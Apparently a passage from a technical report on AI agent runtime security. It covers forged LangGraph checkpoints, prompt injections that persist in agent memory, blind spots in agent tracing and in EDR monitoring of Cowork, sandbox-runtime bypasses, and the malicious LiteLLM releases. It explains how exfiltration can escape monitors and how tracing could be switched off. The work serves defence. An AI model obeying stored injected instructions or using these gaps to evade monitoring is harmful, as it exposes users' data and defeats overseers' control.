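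The March fix was different because updating did not make the loader block unknown types. By default, the loader still rebuilds them and logs a warning. To block them, developers must turn on strict mode with `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` or supply a list of permitted types. The default was the same eight months later, when the documentation in LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), released on 14 November, warned that the serializer allows any Python type and told developers of new applications to restrict it. A security scanner that checks only version numbers would therefore mark an application as fixed even if its loader still accepted unknown types.

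Strict mode is probably optional for compatibility reasons. UiPath, an automation company, describes the problem in *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*. Its LangChain add-on saves its own types in users' checkpoints, and users saw a warning every time they resumed a run. UiPath could list its types as permitted, but supplying a list turns on strict mode for the whole application. Any user-defined type missing from the list would then come back as plain data, which could break the user's program.

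UiPath also found that setting the list in LangGraph's configuration file had no effect in the development version of the server. The server started without an error even when UiPath entered an obviously invalid value. A developer who relied on that file could wrongly believe that the loader was strict.

In strict mode, LangGraph can build the list itself from the types the developer has declared for the agent's state. This should prevent most of the breakage, but it works only with storage components that support it. With others, LangGraph may skip the restriction and log a warning. Developers can also replace the loading function with their own, which bypasses the list.

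### Instructions that return with the saved state

Saved state can be harmful even if it contains only ordinary text. Suppose an agent sorts a project's bug reports every morning in a new sandbox. On Monday, a report contains a hidden instruction to remember that a certain package is the team's approved choice. The agent writes this in its notes, and the runtime deletes the sandbox. On Tuesday the sandbox is clean, but the runtime loads the notes, and the agent recommends the attacker's package.

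Anthropic lists four places where an injected instruction can survive in this way: a product's memory feature, the CLAUDE.md files that hold standing instructions for Claude Code, mounted workspaces, and the folders where scheduled or long-running agents keep their state. The agent reloads the instruction each time it starts. Anthropic's engineers compare this to the methods intruders use to keep access to a computer after breaking in.

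The model may be more likely to follow the instruction on Tuesday than on Monday, because text that first came from a stranger's bug report is now among the agent's own notes. The model cannot tell where the instruction came from unless the runtime has recorded the source. The text that Lasso's malicious package added to OpenClaw's SOUL.md had even more authority, because it was part of the agent's instructions. OpenAI's agents showed that notes can also survive in places the runtime does not manage, such as a package service.

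Persistence also gives one injection many chances to work. If the model follows a stored instruction with probability *q* in each session, and the sessions are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* sessions is:

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

In Anthropic's benchmark, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, an agent that loaded the instruction every day for a year would have about a 31% chance of following it at least once. This figure is only illustrative, because the benchmark rate is an average over many attacks and repeated sessions with the same text are not independent. A particular instruction might work on the first day or never. The calculation also assumes that the text is already in memory, but the agent might have refused to save it.

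How far the instruction spreads depends on whether the agent saves it in a LangGraph checkpoint or a store. A checkpoint belongs to one thread, which is usually a single conversation, so an instruction in a checkpoint returns only when that thread resumes. A store holds facts and preferences that many threads can use, so an instruction there could affect unrelated tasks, or other users if the application shares the store between them. An engineer cleaning up after an attack has to check both, because deleting a thread's checkpoints leaves the store unchanged.

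### Protecting saved state

| Defence | Forged checkpoint that runs code | Injected instruction that the agent saved |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted types | The loader refuses types that are not on the list | No effect, because text is always permitted |
| Signed or encrypted checkpoints | The loader can reject data that someone changed without the key | No effect, because the runtime signs or encrypts the instruction itself |
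| Separate write permissions | Fewer programs and people can replace a checkpoint | A run that reads strangers' text cannot change long-term memory |
| Inspection on load | Too late if the loader has already rebuilt the objects | It may catch the instruction |

**Restricting the types the loader can create** is the most direct defence against code execution, because it stops the loader from calling arbitrary functions. It works however the forged data reaches the loader, so it would have stopped Porat's attack even with the SQL injection flaw still open. However, an attacker can still use any permitted type that does something dangerous when the loader creates it.

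**Signing and encryption.** A signature lets the loader check that a checkpoint came from the runtime and hasn't been changed since. Some encryption methods provide the same check, but others only hide the contents. For most deployments, LangChain recommends its built-in AES encryption, which uses one key for the whole deployment. It also lets developers supply their own encryption with a different key for each customer, which would prevent someone from passing off one customer's checkpoint as another's. According to LangChain's documentation, the built-in method covers checkpoints and any JSON fields developers select, while custom encryption can also cover stores and scheduled jobs.

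An attacker who can write to the database but lacks the key could not forge a checkpoint that passes this check. The check would not have stopped the first LangGraph flaw, because the application itself saved the attacker's data and would have signed or encrypted it. The loader must also refuse records with no signature or encryption. If it accepts them so that old checkpoints still work, an attacker can leave the protection out. A valid signature also does not show that a checkpoint is current. Someone who restored an old one could revive an approval that the agent had already used, unless the runtime separately recorded which checkpoint was the latest.

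Encrypted checkpoints still need restrictions on which types can be loaded. LangChain's *EncryptedSerializer* shows that the encrypting serializer wraps JsonPlusSerializer by default. After decryption, the ordinary loader rebuilds the objects under its usual rules. If an attacker obtains the key or gets the runtime to save harmful data, those rules are the only remaining protection.

LangGraph's maintainers advise developers to restrict write access to the checkpoint store and to change its credentials if they suspect an intrusion. The worker needs write access to save its progress, but the tool sandbox, reporting programs and other applications usually do not. The same applies to the cache.

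Permissions are also the most dependable defence against harmful text. In the bug-report example, the agent could have read-only access to its long-term notes and send proposed additions to a person or a separate program for approval. The runtime would still save the day's conversation in a checkpoint, so an interrupted run could resume, but the next morning's run would start without that conversation. The agent would learn more slowly from its work, and frequent approval requests could again cause fatigue.

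Anthropic expects wider use of classifiers that check an agent's saved context at the start of a session. These could catch an instruction that earlier filters missed, or one that the agent saved before the developer installed any filter. But a sentence such as "use this package for new projects" looks the same whether it came from the developer or an attacker. A record of where each note came from would make the two easier to tell apart, since a package preference from a stranger's bug report deserves more suspicion than one from the developer.

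A runtime should verify a checkpoint's signature before deserializing it, rebuild only permitted types, and then inspect the text before the model receives it. The order matters because a classifier can read the agent's messages only after the runtime loads them, and an unrestricted loader would run the attacker's code during that step. Claude Code had a similar fault when it executed a project's hooks before asking whether the user trusted the project.

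## What traces of an agent run show and miss

A trace consists mainly of model calls and tool calls. A forged LangGraph checkpoint can run an attacker's code without any tool call, so an engineer who reads the trace afterward may find nothing unusual. Even for an ordinary tool call, the runtime's settings determine how much the trace shows.

### One tool call in two formats

OpenAI's Agents SDK has its own tracing. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, publishes conventions that any agent framework can follow. Both divide a trace into spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. A span has a start time, an end time and usually a link to the larger operation it belongs to.

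Suppose the developer in the pull-request task gives the agent a tool named `run_tests`, which runs one test file in the sandbox. The model calls the tool, which returns a failure 2.4 seconds later. The values below are invented, but the fields come from OpenAI's *Tracing module* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Field | Agents SDK by default | OpenTelemetry by default |
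|---|---|---|
| Operation | `function` | `execute_tool` |
| Tool | `run_tests` | `run_tests` |
| Start and end | 10:04:07.0 to 10:04:09.4 | 10:04:07.0 to 10:04:09.4 |
| Arguments | `{"file": "test_invoice.py"}` | Absent unless the developer opts in |
| Result | `1 failed: expected 120, got 100` | Absent unless the developer opts in |

An engineer can tell which test failed and why from the SDK's trace, but can tell only that some test ran for 2.4 seconds from the OpenTelemetry trace. The difference is larger for a general tool that runs any shell command, because every command then has the same name.

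According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, the SDK traces model calls, tool calls and tool outputs by default in applications that run on a server. A separate setting controls whether the spans include potentially sensitive content. The SDK's code on GitHub (2025) turns this setting on by default and treats any value it doesn't recognise as "off", so a developer who mistypes "true" would lose the content of every trace without a warning. OpenAI's *RunConfig* explains that the SDK still creates the spans when this setting is off, which leaves a trace much like OpenTelemetry's default.

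OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and may contain personal data. It suggests putting them in spans only where the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, for example during testing. For production systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span.

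These are recommendations, and compatible products don't have to follow them. Sentry's *Data Privacy* says that the company's agent monitoring collects prompts, tool arguments and tool results unless the developer turns this off. An add-on for OpenAI's SDK, *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, also logs prompts and replies by default, despite having "OpenTelemetry" in its name. Developers therefore have to check each package's settings. The conventions are also still changing. The April 2026 version had the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says that the project now maintains them in a separate repository.

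Even a trace with full content can be ambiguous. When OpenAI's SDK exports a tool span, it replaces any result that Python treats as false with an empty value. If a tool checks whether a branch is protected and returns `False`, the exported result looks the same as if the tool had returned nothing.

### The command and what it did

A tool span contains the arguments the model supplied and the result that came back. Between the two, a test command can start other programs, read files and open network connections. According to an unofficial copy of the SDK's guide, *Tracing*, the SDK traces runs, agents, model calls, function tools, guardrails (automatic checks), handoffs between agents, and audio by default. The guide does not list processes, files or network connections among them.

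OpenAI's *Tracing* guide for its hosted Agents API includes a recorded example of a turn lasting 1 minute 37 seconds, in which a main agent and two subagents produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. One subagent's two-second command appears as a single span. If that command had started a script that contacted an outside server, the trace would show the connection only if it appeared in the command's arguments or output.

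A program's output is also weak evidence of what it did, because the program wrote it. A malicious test can copy a private file and then print "1 passed". In Lasso's test of OpenShell, a tool trace could have contained the installation command the user wanted but not the pull request the script used to publish the keys. A trace of the attack on Cursor could have contained only a harmless `git branch`.

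Some tool calls may have no span. OpenTelemetry notes that applications often execute tools directly and that automatic tracing may not cover those calls, so it encourages developers to add the spans by hand. If a developer forgets one, the model's request for the tool may still appear in the trace of the model call, but only if the runtime records the content of model replies.

A monitor in the operating system can fill many of these gaps because it can observe system calls. The research system *AgentSight* (2025) observes agents from this level. Kernel events have the opposite weakness to tool spans, because they identify the process that opened a file but not the instruction that led to it. The monitor has to match events to instructions, for instance by following the chain of processes that started with the agent's command. This is difficult when a command leaves a program running in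 the background, because the program may act during a later, unrelated tool call.

Stronger isolation makes this kind of monitoring harder. A monitor on the host can observe system calls made in a process sandbox or a container, but few system calls made inside a microVM reach the host. The monitor could run inside the guest, but an attacker who gained root access there might switch it off.

### Why security software could not see into Cowork

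Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor programs, files and connections. It raises alerts and can usually stop a suspicious program. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to businesses, security teams at those businesses asked why their EDR software could not monitor what the agent was doing.

The cause was Cowork's virtual machine, which Anthropic had chosen in order to isolate and contain Claude. Everything inside it appeared to the EDR software as one hypervisor process, so the software could detect that the virtual machine was running but could not inspect the programs that Claude started there.

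Anthropic's current answer is to let administrators export event logs in OpenTelemetry's format. It concedes that this "is not the same as live monitoring", because administrators retrieve the logs only after the event. The logs are also weaker evidence than EDR data, because EDR software observes a program independently, whereas the logs come from Cowork, the product that administrators want to check. They might omit something that Cowork failed to detect.

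Host software can still observe the few points where Cowork accesses the host computer. In the SharedRoot attack, for example, EDR software might have detected the virtualization process opening a file of cloud credentials, but only if someone had written a rule for that case. It could not have identified which program in the guest requested the file.

Security software can also observe the local MCP servers that Anthropic moved to the host, but moving them gave up the virtual machine's protection. Anthropic advises other developers to plan early for discussing this with security teams, some of which are required to monitor every computer.

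### A leak that looks like a success

When hidden instructions made Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account, Anthropic's API accepted the upload. OpenTelemetry's format adds an error type to a tool span only if the operation fails. With the default fields, a theft and a legitimate upload could therefore produce the same record, with a tool name, a duration and no error.

An alert that counts errors may respond to the wrong event. It could fire when a proxy blocks a harmful upload, as in Red Hat's experiment, but would not fire when an upload succeeds, as the one to GitHub did in Lasso's test.

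A fuller trace can contain evidence of such a leak. Anthropic's engineers argue that no signal is left to find once the leak has happened, which is right for a log that contains only destinations and outcomes. In the Cowork attack, a trace with tool results would probably have contained the hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. An engineer who already suspected that session could have found them, but nothing in the outcome would have distinguished the session from thousands of ordinary ones.

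The trace of a leak may also be missing, because operators often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If a company keeps a random 10%, there is a 90% chance that it discards the trace of any particular leak. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should supply at the start of a span so that a sampling system can use them. For a tool call, the list contains only the type of operation, so a sampling decision made at that point cannot favour calls with suspicious arguments. A company can instead decide after the run, but then it has to hold every trace until the run ends.

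Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model receives them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks. Its later fix for Cowork applies the same principle to outgoing requests.

### A trace and a journal

The hosted Agents API builds a trace only after a turn ends, and users can receive the agent's answer before the trace is ready. In OpenAI's example, the turn takes 97 seconds, so the trace of a key theft during it would not be ready until at least the end of the turn. Bots first used the decoy AWS keys after a median of 51 seconds. If a turn included an hour of tests, a thief could have much longer to use stolen keys before the trace was ready.

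The Agents SDK exports spans faster, sending them in the background every few seconds and sending the rest when the process exits normally. If the process crashes or an operator kills it, the spans from the last few seconds may be missing, although they are often the ones an engineer most wants to read. Developers can force an immediate export at the end of a job, but that doesn't help if the job doesn't finish.

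A durable execution journal resembles a trace because it also lists completed steps and their results in order, but recovery depends on the journal. If the runtime loses a journal entry, the resumed run can send a payment again, while a lost trace span makes an investigation harder. A developer can sample a trace, shorten its messages or remove its contents, but doing the same to a journal could break recovery. The journal therefore needs at least as much protection as a full trace.

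A journal also can't fully replace a trace, because it keeps only what is needed for recovery. An engineer trying to explain a duplicate payment needs to know about both attempts, but Restate's journal keeps the result of only one.

Nor can an engineer reproduce a run completely from its journal. Because it reuses old results, journal replay can reveal how the agent loop reached a decision, but not whether the model would make the same decision again or what a command did to the workspace. To run the agent again under the same conditions, an engineer needs:

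- the system prompt, the message list and the tool definitions
- the exact model and its settings
- the version of the agent loop's code
- a snapshot of the workspace from the right moment
- the replies of outside services, and any times or random values the program used.

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model that the application requested, such as `gpt-4`, and the version that answered, such as `gpt-4-0613`. It can also record the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and the seed, a number that starts the random process. Reusing a seed makes the same reply more likely but doesn't guarantee it. OpenTelemetry doesn't record the system prompt or messages by default, and it recommends leaving out tool definitions too because they can be large.

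An engineer who repeats an agent's run should not let it contact live services, because it could send the same email or payment again. A safer test supplies the recorded replies from outside services and changes one thing at a time. For example, to find out whether a sentence in a bug report misled the agent, the engineer could remove it and ask the model for its next reply. One different reply proves little because model replies vary, so the engineer has to repeat the test several times both with and without the sentence.

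### Secrets in the trace

A more detailed trace is more useful to an investigator, but also to anyone who steals it. Apache's *Agent Runtime Trace* gives examples of sensitive data that can enter a trace: an API key that an agent receives as input and prints while debugging, a login token that a tool returns, or personal data that the agent processes. A credential proxy reduces this risk because the real key never reaches the agent. Marking an environment variable as ephemeral in the SDK offers less protection, because a failing test that prints its environment can still put the value into a tool result and then into the trace.

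A trace can contain many copies of a key that a tool returned only once. The agent loop adds the tool's result to the message list and normally includes it in every later model call. If the runtime records tool results and the full input of each model call, the trace contains 11 copies of the key after ten more calls. Removing the separately recorded tool results would delete only one copy, leaving ten in the recorded model inputs.

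Error messages can also expose user data. Apache's setting for hiding user data keeps the full text of errors and details of where in the program they occurred. *Trace config*, from Future AGI, a company that sells agent monitoring, warns that a model provider's error message may quote the prompt, so the company has a separate setting that hides an error's details but keeps its type.

By default, the Agents SDK sends traces to OpenAI, though developers can add another destination or replace OpenAI's. The SDK can send traces to OpenAI even when the agent uses another company's model, so a developer who chose a different provider for privacy reasons could still send prompts to OpenAI. Organisations whose agreement with OpenAI forbids it to retain their data cannot use its tracing.

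Turning off tracing may not keep sensitive data out of every log. In *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that tracing had stopped but the data still appeared in OpenAI's dashboard logs. The user had also set two options meant to keep model and tool data out of logs. This is a single unconfirmed report, and the explanation may be that those options control logs on the developer's machine, while OpenAI stores the model's responses separately.

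In the hosted Agents API, a program can export traces using a key with permission to read traces or one with the broader permission to read agents. A company that gives a status dashboard the broader key may therefore also give the dashboard access to every recorded prompt and tool result.

A trace can also carry a prompt injection. After posting a working attack in Slack, Anthropic's engineers concluded that "the investigation tooling is also an attack surface". If a company uses a model to search its traces for attacks, that model will read the same hidden instructions that misled the first agent, so it should have no tools it could use to carry them out.

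### From a record to a control

Preventing a harmful call means refusing it before the runtime executes it, and the Agents SDK's trace interface is poorly suited to that. The SDK notifies a trace processor when each span starts and ends, but OpenAI tells developers to make the processor return quickly and handle its own errors so that it doesn't disrupt the agent. Approvals, guardrails and proxies are better places to refuse a call, and the trace can then record the refusal.

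Live monitoring can detect patterns that no single call reveals. For instance, an agent may have permission to read a configuration file and to contact GitHub, but doing one soon after the other may deserve attention. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* recommends session events for following an agent's progress, and a monitoring program could use them without waiting for the finished trace. The program might be too late to stop the first harmful call, especially one that takes only two seconds, but it could prevent the next one.

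Someone must also have the authority to act on an alert, as OpenAI found when its staff received the June alert and let the run continue. The company running the agent should decide beforehand who can stop a run and how. In Cowork, for example, each virtual machine has its own token with limited rights. Anthropic can revoke that token, which cuts off the agent's access to Anthropic's API but lets the employee continue working.

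Software can react faster than a person but also stops harmless runs. If a monitor wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, the probability that it interrupts a harmless run of *n* calls is:

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. A monitor with that error rate would wrongly interrupt about 4% of runs with 10 calls and 55% of runs with 200. Ending all those runs would make long tasks very hard to finish. Pausing them is more practical, and durable execution helps because a run can continue from its saved state after a person checks the alert.

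The record must also survive an attack on the agent. In the Agents SDK, one environment variable or one line of code turns tracing off, and another line replaces the program that receives the spans. Code in the sandbox cannot change these settings if the sandbox is separate from the agent loop, but an attacker who gets code into the loop's process, for example through a forged checkpoint, could.

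The agent loop should send its spans promptly to another machine, using a credential that can add records but not change or delete them. An attacker who takes over the loop could still stop sending spans or send false ones, but could not erase those already sent. The monitoring system can raise an alert if spans suddenly stop arriving.

A second record, made outside the agent loop, makes false spans easier to detect. An egress proxy can log each connection independently, and an engineer can look for connections that no tool call explains. The proxy has to log enough detail to compare connections with tool calls, which Docker's did not. The agents also must not be able to access the monitoring system's credentials, which OpenAI failed to ensure in July.

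## How shared open-source components spread fixes and faults

Most teams building an agent runtime take the tracing, the sandbox or the code that loads checkpoints from an open-source package, along with that package's defaults and faults. Faults can also spread without a shared package, when developers follow the same protocol or copy the same example.

### A sandbox that other agents can adopt

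In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code's process sandbox as a separate open-source package, sandbox-runtime. It is meant to confine any process, including whole agents and MCP servers, without a container. Developers of other agents can run each command the model requests through the program `srt`, or call the package from the agent loop. A settings file lists the files a command may not read, the folders it may write to and the domains it may contact. The package enforces these limits with the same operating-system mechanisms and local proxies that Claude Code uses.

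Developers who adopt the package can sandbox more than Claude Code does. Anthropic explains that running the whole Claude Code process inside an isolation boundary also restricts the file tools, hooks and MCP servers that the built-in sandbox does not cover.

In April 2026, the package catalogue Ecosyste.ms showed 342,507 downloads in a month for the open-source package *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime*, and 238 forks, which are copies that other developers can change. Automated builds download packages repeatedly, so there are probably far fewer users than downloads. Desktop Insights, which tracks the packages inside desktop apps, lists it in Microsoft's code editor VS Code, VSCodium, a preview version of Windsurf, Alma and Ritemark. VSCodium and Windsurf are based on VS Code, so their developers may have inherited the package without choosing it.

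Microsoft also publishes its own fork, which Pkg Stats' *@vscode/sandbox-runtime* describes as an adaptation for VS Code. Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default, but VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that turning on VS Code's sandbox does not block outgoing connections. The guide does not name the package that enforces the sandbox, but either way, a developer who expected Claude Code's default would leave the network open.

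### An empty list that opened the network

Versions of sandbox-runtime before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network sandbox when the list of allowed domains was empty, so sandboxed code could make outside connections (GitLab, *CVE-2025-66479*, 2025). A developer who wanted an agent to have no network access would naturally have left that list empty.

Guan (2025), in *allowedDomains*, traced the fault to a single line of code. The program started a filtering proxy only if the list contained at least one domain. This was correct, because with an empty list the proxy would have nothing to let through. But the same check also controlled whether the program restricted the network at all, so an empty list left network access unrestricted.

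| `allowedDomains` setting | Intended effect | Effect before version 0.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No network limits | No network limits |
| Empty list | No network access | No network limits |
| `example.com` | Access to that domain only | Access to that domain only |

The fix separated these into two decisions. The package still restricted the network only if the developer had supplied a network setting, so another agent's developer could adopt the sandbox without getting the strict default that Claude Code's users had.

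GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 2.3 out of 10, assuming that the attacker already has high privileges on the machine and that little confidential data is lost. Neither assumption fits a coding agent well, because instructions hidden in a repository could lead the agent to run an upload command, and by default the sandbox lets commands read the user's cloud credentials. The flaw affected only some configurations, but the people who chose an empty list were those who most wanted the network closed. In Guan's test of Claude Code with an empty list, code could scan the internal network and send data to outside servers.

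A developer with the username bendrucker reported the flaw on GitHub on 18 November 2025, and Guan reported it independently three days later. Anthropic fixed the package on 24 November and Claude Code on 26 November. Claude Code's release notes mentioned only a fix to "proxy DNS resolution". GitHub's advisory, which CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025) dates to 4 December, names only the package. When Guan asked for a separate advisory for Claude Code, Anthropic replied that the root cause was in the library.

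Anthropic was right about where the fault lay, but an advisory also has to reach the people who need to act on it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* quotes Guan's objection that most Claude Code users do not know the library by name. An automatic update would have closed the network for them, but they also needed to be told to check what their agents had sent out between 20 October and 26 November and to replace any exposed keys.

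The same article describes a second flaw in the sandbox, which attackers could exploit even when the list contained a domain. If the policy allowed every address ending in `.google.com`, code in the sandbox could request a name made up of the attacker's address, a null byte (a character that many programs treat as the end of a text) and `.google.com`. The proxy checked the ending and approved the request, but the operating system stopped reading the name at the null byte and connected to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic published the fix in the package's repository on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code on 31 March. It issued no CVE identifier, the number that security scanners use to look up a known flaw.

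### Forty minutes of malicious LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI quarantined them. The maintainers nevertheless ask anyone who installed or upgraded the library before 16:00 that day to check the version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that the LiteLLM team had worked with PyPI to delete both releases by 16:00.

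Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in LiteLLM's gateway, a server that passes model requests to the various providers. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes whenever it starts, so the code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM, as long as the library was installed beside them. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes what the second version did:

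1. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables, shell history and cryptocurrency wallets.
2. It encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that resembled LiteLLM's own but did not belong to it.
3. If it found a Kubernetes access token, it read the secrets of the whole cluster and tried to install a back door on every machine there. It tried to install the same back door on the local machine.

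FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, discovered the attack by accident. One of its engineers was using Cursor with an MCP plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and the installation fetched the new release. The malicious file started another Python process, which ran the file again and started another, until the machine crashed. Without this bug in the malware, the releases might have stayed available much longer.

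FutureSearch does not name the plugin, and neither account documents any other affected agent project. LiteLLM warns that agent frameworks, MCP servers and tools for coordinating models could have installed a malicious version, because many of them depend on the library without pinning its version. A developer could therefore have received the malware without knowing that their agent used LiteLLM.

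### Malicious code in the agent loop's own process

A sandbox around an agent's tools would not have stopped this attack, because the malicious code runs in the agent loop's process. Such a sandbox does not stop a forged LangGraph checkpoint for the same reason. The loop uses LiteLLM to call the model, so the library has that process's access to files, keys and the network. The malicious code in version 1.82.8 could run before the loop had contacted a model.

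OpenAI recommends moving the loop out of the sandbox, but doing so gathers the keys in the process that loads LiteLLM and every other library the loop needs.

The loop can have its own boundary. An egress allowlist containing only the model provider's exact address would have blocked the connection to `models.litellm.cloud`. A credential proxy on another machine would have prevented the malware from stealing the model key, though not from misusing it. Without a Kubernetes token on the worker, the malware could not have reached the cluster's secrets. These limits are easier to set for the loop than for a coding sandbox, because the loop usually contacts only a few known services. But malware written for a particular agent could send data out through one of those services, as the attackers of Cowork did with Anthropic's API.

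Dholakia and Jaff believe that the attack on LiteLLM began with another shared component, the open-source security scanner Trivy, through which the attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials. LiteLLM ran Trivy whenever it built a release but had not pinned its version, so the build fetched a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the long-lived passwords for PyPI and other registries stored there. The attackers went on to publish two unsafe packages.

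LiteLLM has since separated its tests, security scans and publishing, and it is replacing the permanent publishing passwords with temporary credentials.

### Who should make an MCP server safe to start

Many agents connect to tools through the official development kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). To use a local MCP server, an application typically passes the kit a command, and the kit runs it to start the server on the same machine. In April 2026, the security firm OX Security reported this as an unsafe default. A stranger who can influence an application's server settings may be able to run any program with the application's access. The maintainers replied that developers are responsible for configuring the kits safely.

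Their reply is partly convincing. The function is meant to start programs, and a kit cannot distinguish a command from the application's owner from one sent by a stranger. A list of permitted commands would help little, since a permitted command can start other programs.

But the reply leaves every application's developer to write the same protection, and some will leave it out. A kit could require the application to register its servers in advance, or it could start each server in a sandbox unless the developer chose otherwise. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime can already confine MCP servers. Some sandboxed servers would stop working until their developers granted them the files or databases they need, and the same kind of breakage kept LangGraph's strict mode optional. The maintainers' position is defensible as a division of responsibility, but it is a poor way to reduce the number of exposed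 applications.

Remote servers avoid this problem but are harder to check. A developer can read a local server's code and pin its version. Anthropic points out that the operator of a remote server can change the server's behaviour at any time after the user approves it.

### How fixes follow faults

LiteLLM's malware spread through a dependency, and the MCP dispute concerns a protocol. Faults can also spread through defaults and examples that developers keep without examining. How a fault spreads determines who must act before a fix takes effect.

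| Route | Example | How a fix spreads | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dependency | The empty-list flaw in sandbox-runtime | Users install a new release | Fixed versions, forks and copies inside other products |
| Copied default | LangGraph's serializer, which accepts any Python type | The maintainers change the default, or each developer changes a setting | A stricter default may break existing programs |
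| Shared protocol | MCP kits that run the command they receive | Each kit changes, and then each application updates its kit | The maintainers may not accept that there is a fault |
| Example code | OpenAI's example that runs commands on the host when `USE_DOCKER` has no value | Each developer edits their own copy | Nothing connects the copy to the corrected original |

A shared dependency is the easiest of these to fix, but the fix may reach a project later than its developer expects. When a developer installs a package, npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, normally records a range of acceptable versions. For a package numbered 0.0.15, that range contains only 0.0.15. Ecosyste.ms listed 45 versions of sandbox-runtime in its first six months, the newest numbered 0.0.49, so a developer who kept npm's usual setting would have had to choose each upgrade.

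Fixes can take even longer to reach forks. DepScope's *@carderne/sandbox-runtime* lists two separately published versions of Anthropic's package, one of them with 5,906 downloads a week. A fork made before the November fix would have kept the flaw until its maintainer added the correction, and an alert that names only Anthropic's package might not reach the fork's users. Docs.rs' *sandbox-runtime 0.1.1* documents a Rust package that gives Anthropic's repository as its source. If its developer had reproduced the faulty logic, they would have had to rewrite the fix in Rust.

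Finished products can deliver fixes without user action. In its advisory on a different sandbox escape in Claude Code, GitLab notes that users with automatic updates had already received the fix, while those who update manually had to install it. Anthropic took two days to bring the fix for one sandbox-runtime flaw into Claude Code and four days for the other. It maintains both the package and the product, so other companies probably take longer. Before each fix reached Claude Code, anyone could read it in the public repository and work out how to attack products that did not have it yet.

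A fix to example code doesn't automatically reach applications that copied it. If OpenAI changed its example to stop with an error when Docker is missing, new readers would get the safer version, but applications already built from the old one would still run commands on the host. A security scanner would probably miss them, because the copied code is now part of the developer's own code and has no package name or version number to look up.

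Several products can also have the same fault without sharing any code. None of the 12 frameworks and products that Zheng and colleagues surveyed had solved the problem of repeated tool calls, and no single patch could fix them all.

### Fewer faults, but more products at once

The usual argument for sharing code is that more people examine it, though this does not guarantee that they will find a particular flaw. The empty-list flaw supports the argument, since two outsiders found it within days of each other, about a month after the sandbox's release. The null-byte flaw is weaker evidence because its code was public for more than five months before Anthropic published a fix, and Anthropic says its own security team found the problem.

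Suppose 100 agents each have their own sandbox, and each sandbox has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. On average, five agents have a flaw that year, and if the flaws are independent, it is extremely unlikely that all 100 do. Now suppose all 100 share one sandbox, and better review halves the chance to 2.5%. The average falls to 2.5 agents a year, but a flaw now affects all 100 agents at once, which happens about once in 40 years, and in the other years none are affected.

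Sharing a sandbox improves average security but makes failures correlated. For a single developer, the shared sandbox is still the better choice. The risk falls on those who depend on many agents at once, such as large companies or cloud providers, because one exploit works against all of the agents. This also gives attackers more reason to look for one. Most homemade sandboxes would probably do worse than the 5% in this example, so writing another one is seldom the answer. Adding a different kind of layer is more useful. For example, a network rule outside the process sandbox would have kept the network closed while the empty-list flaw was active.

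Users who upgrade quickly receive both fixes and faults sooner. FutureSearch's engineer received the malicious LiteLLM release within about half an hour of its publication because nothing pinned the version. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image specified exact versions. In April 2026, people and automated builds downloaded sandbox-runtime about 320 times every 40 minutes on average, so even a brief compromise of a package with that many downloads could reach many machines. But pinning versions would also have kept the empty-list flaw in place long after Anthropic had corrected it.

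Dholakia and Jaff plan to pin LiteLLM's dependencies to exact versions and add a cooldown, a waiting period before LiteLLM adopts a new release of a dependency. A one-day wait would have outlasted the attack on LiteLLM. But a cooldown works only if someone else examines or installs the release during the wait, and the discovery in March depended on a user who had not waited.

A cooldown also delays urgent fixes unless the developer exempts them. To do so, the developer has to know which releases contain security fixes, and vague release notes like those for Claude Code's network fix and LangGraph's first checkpoint fix make that difficult.
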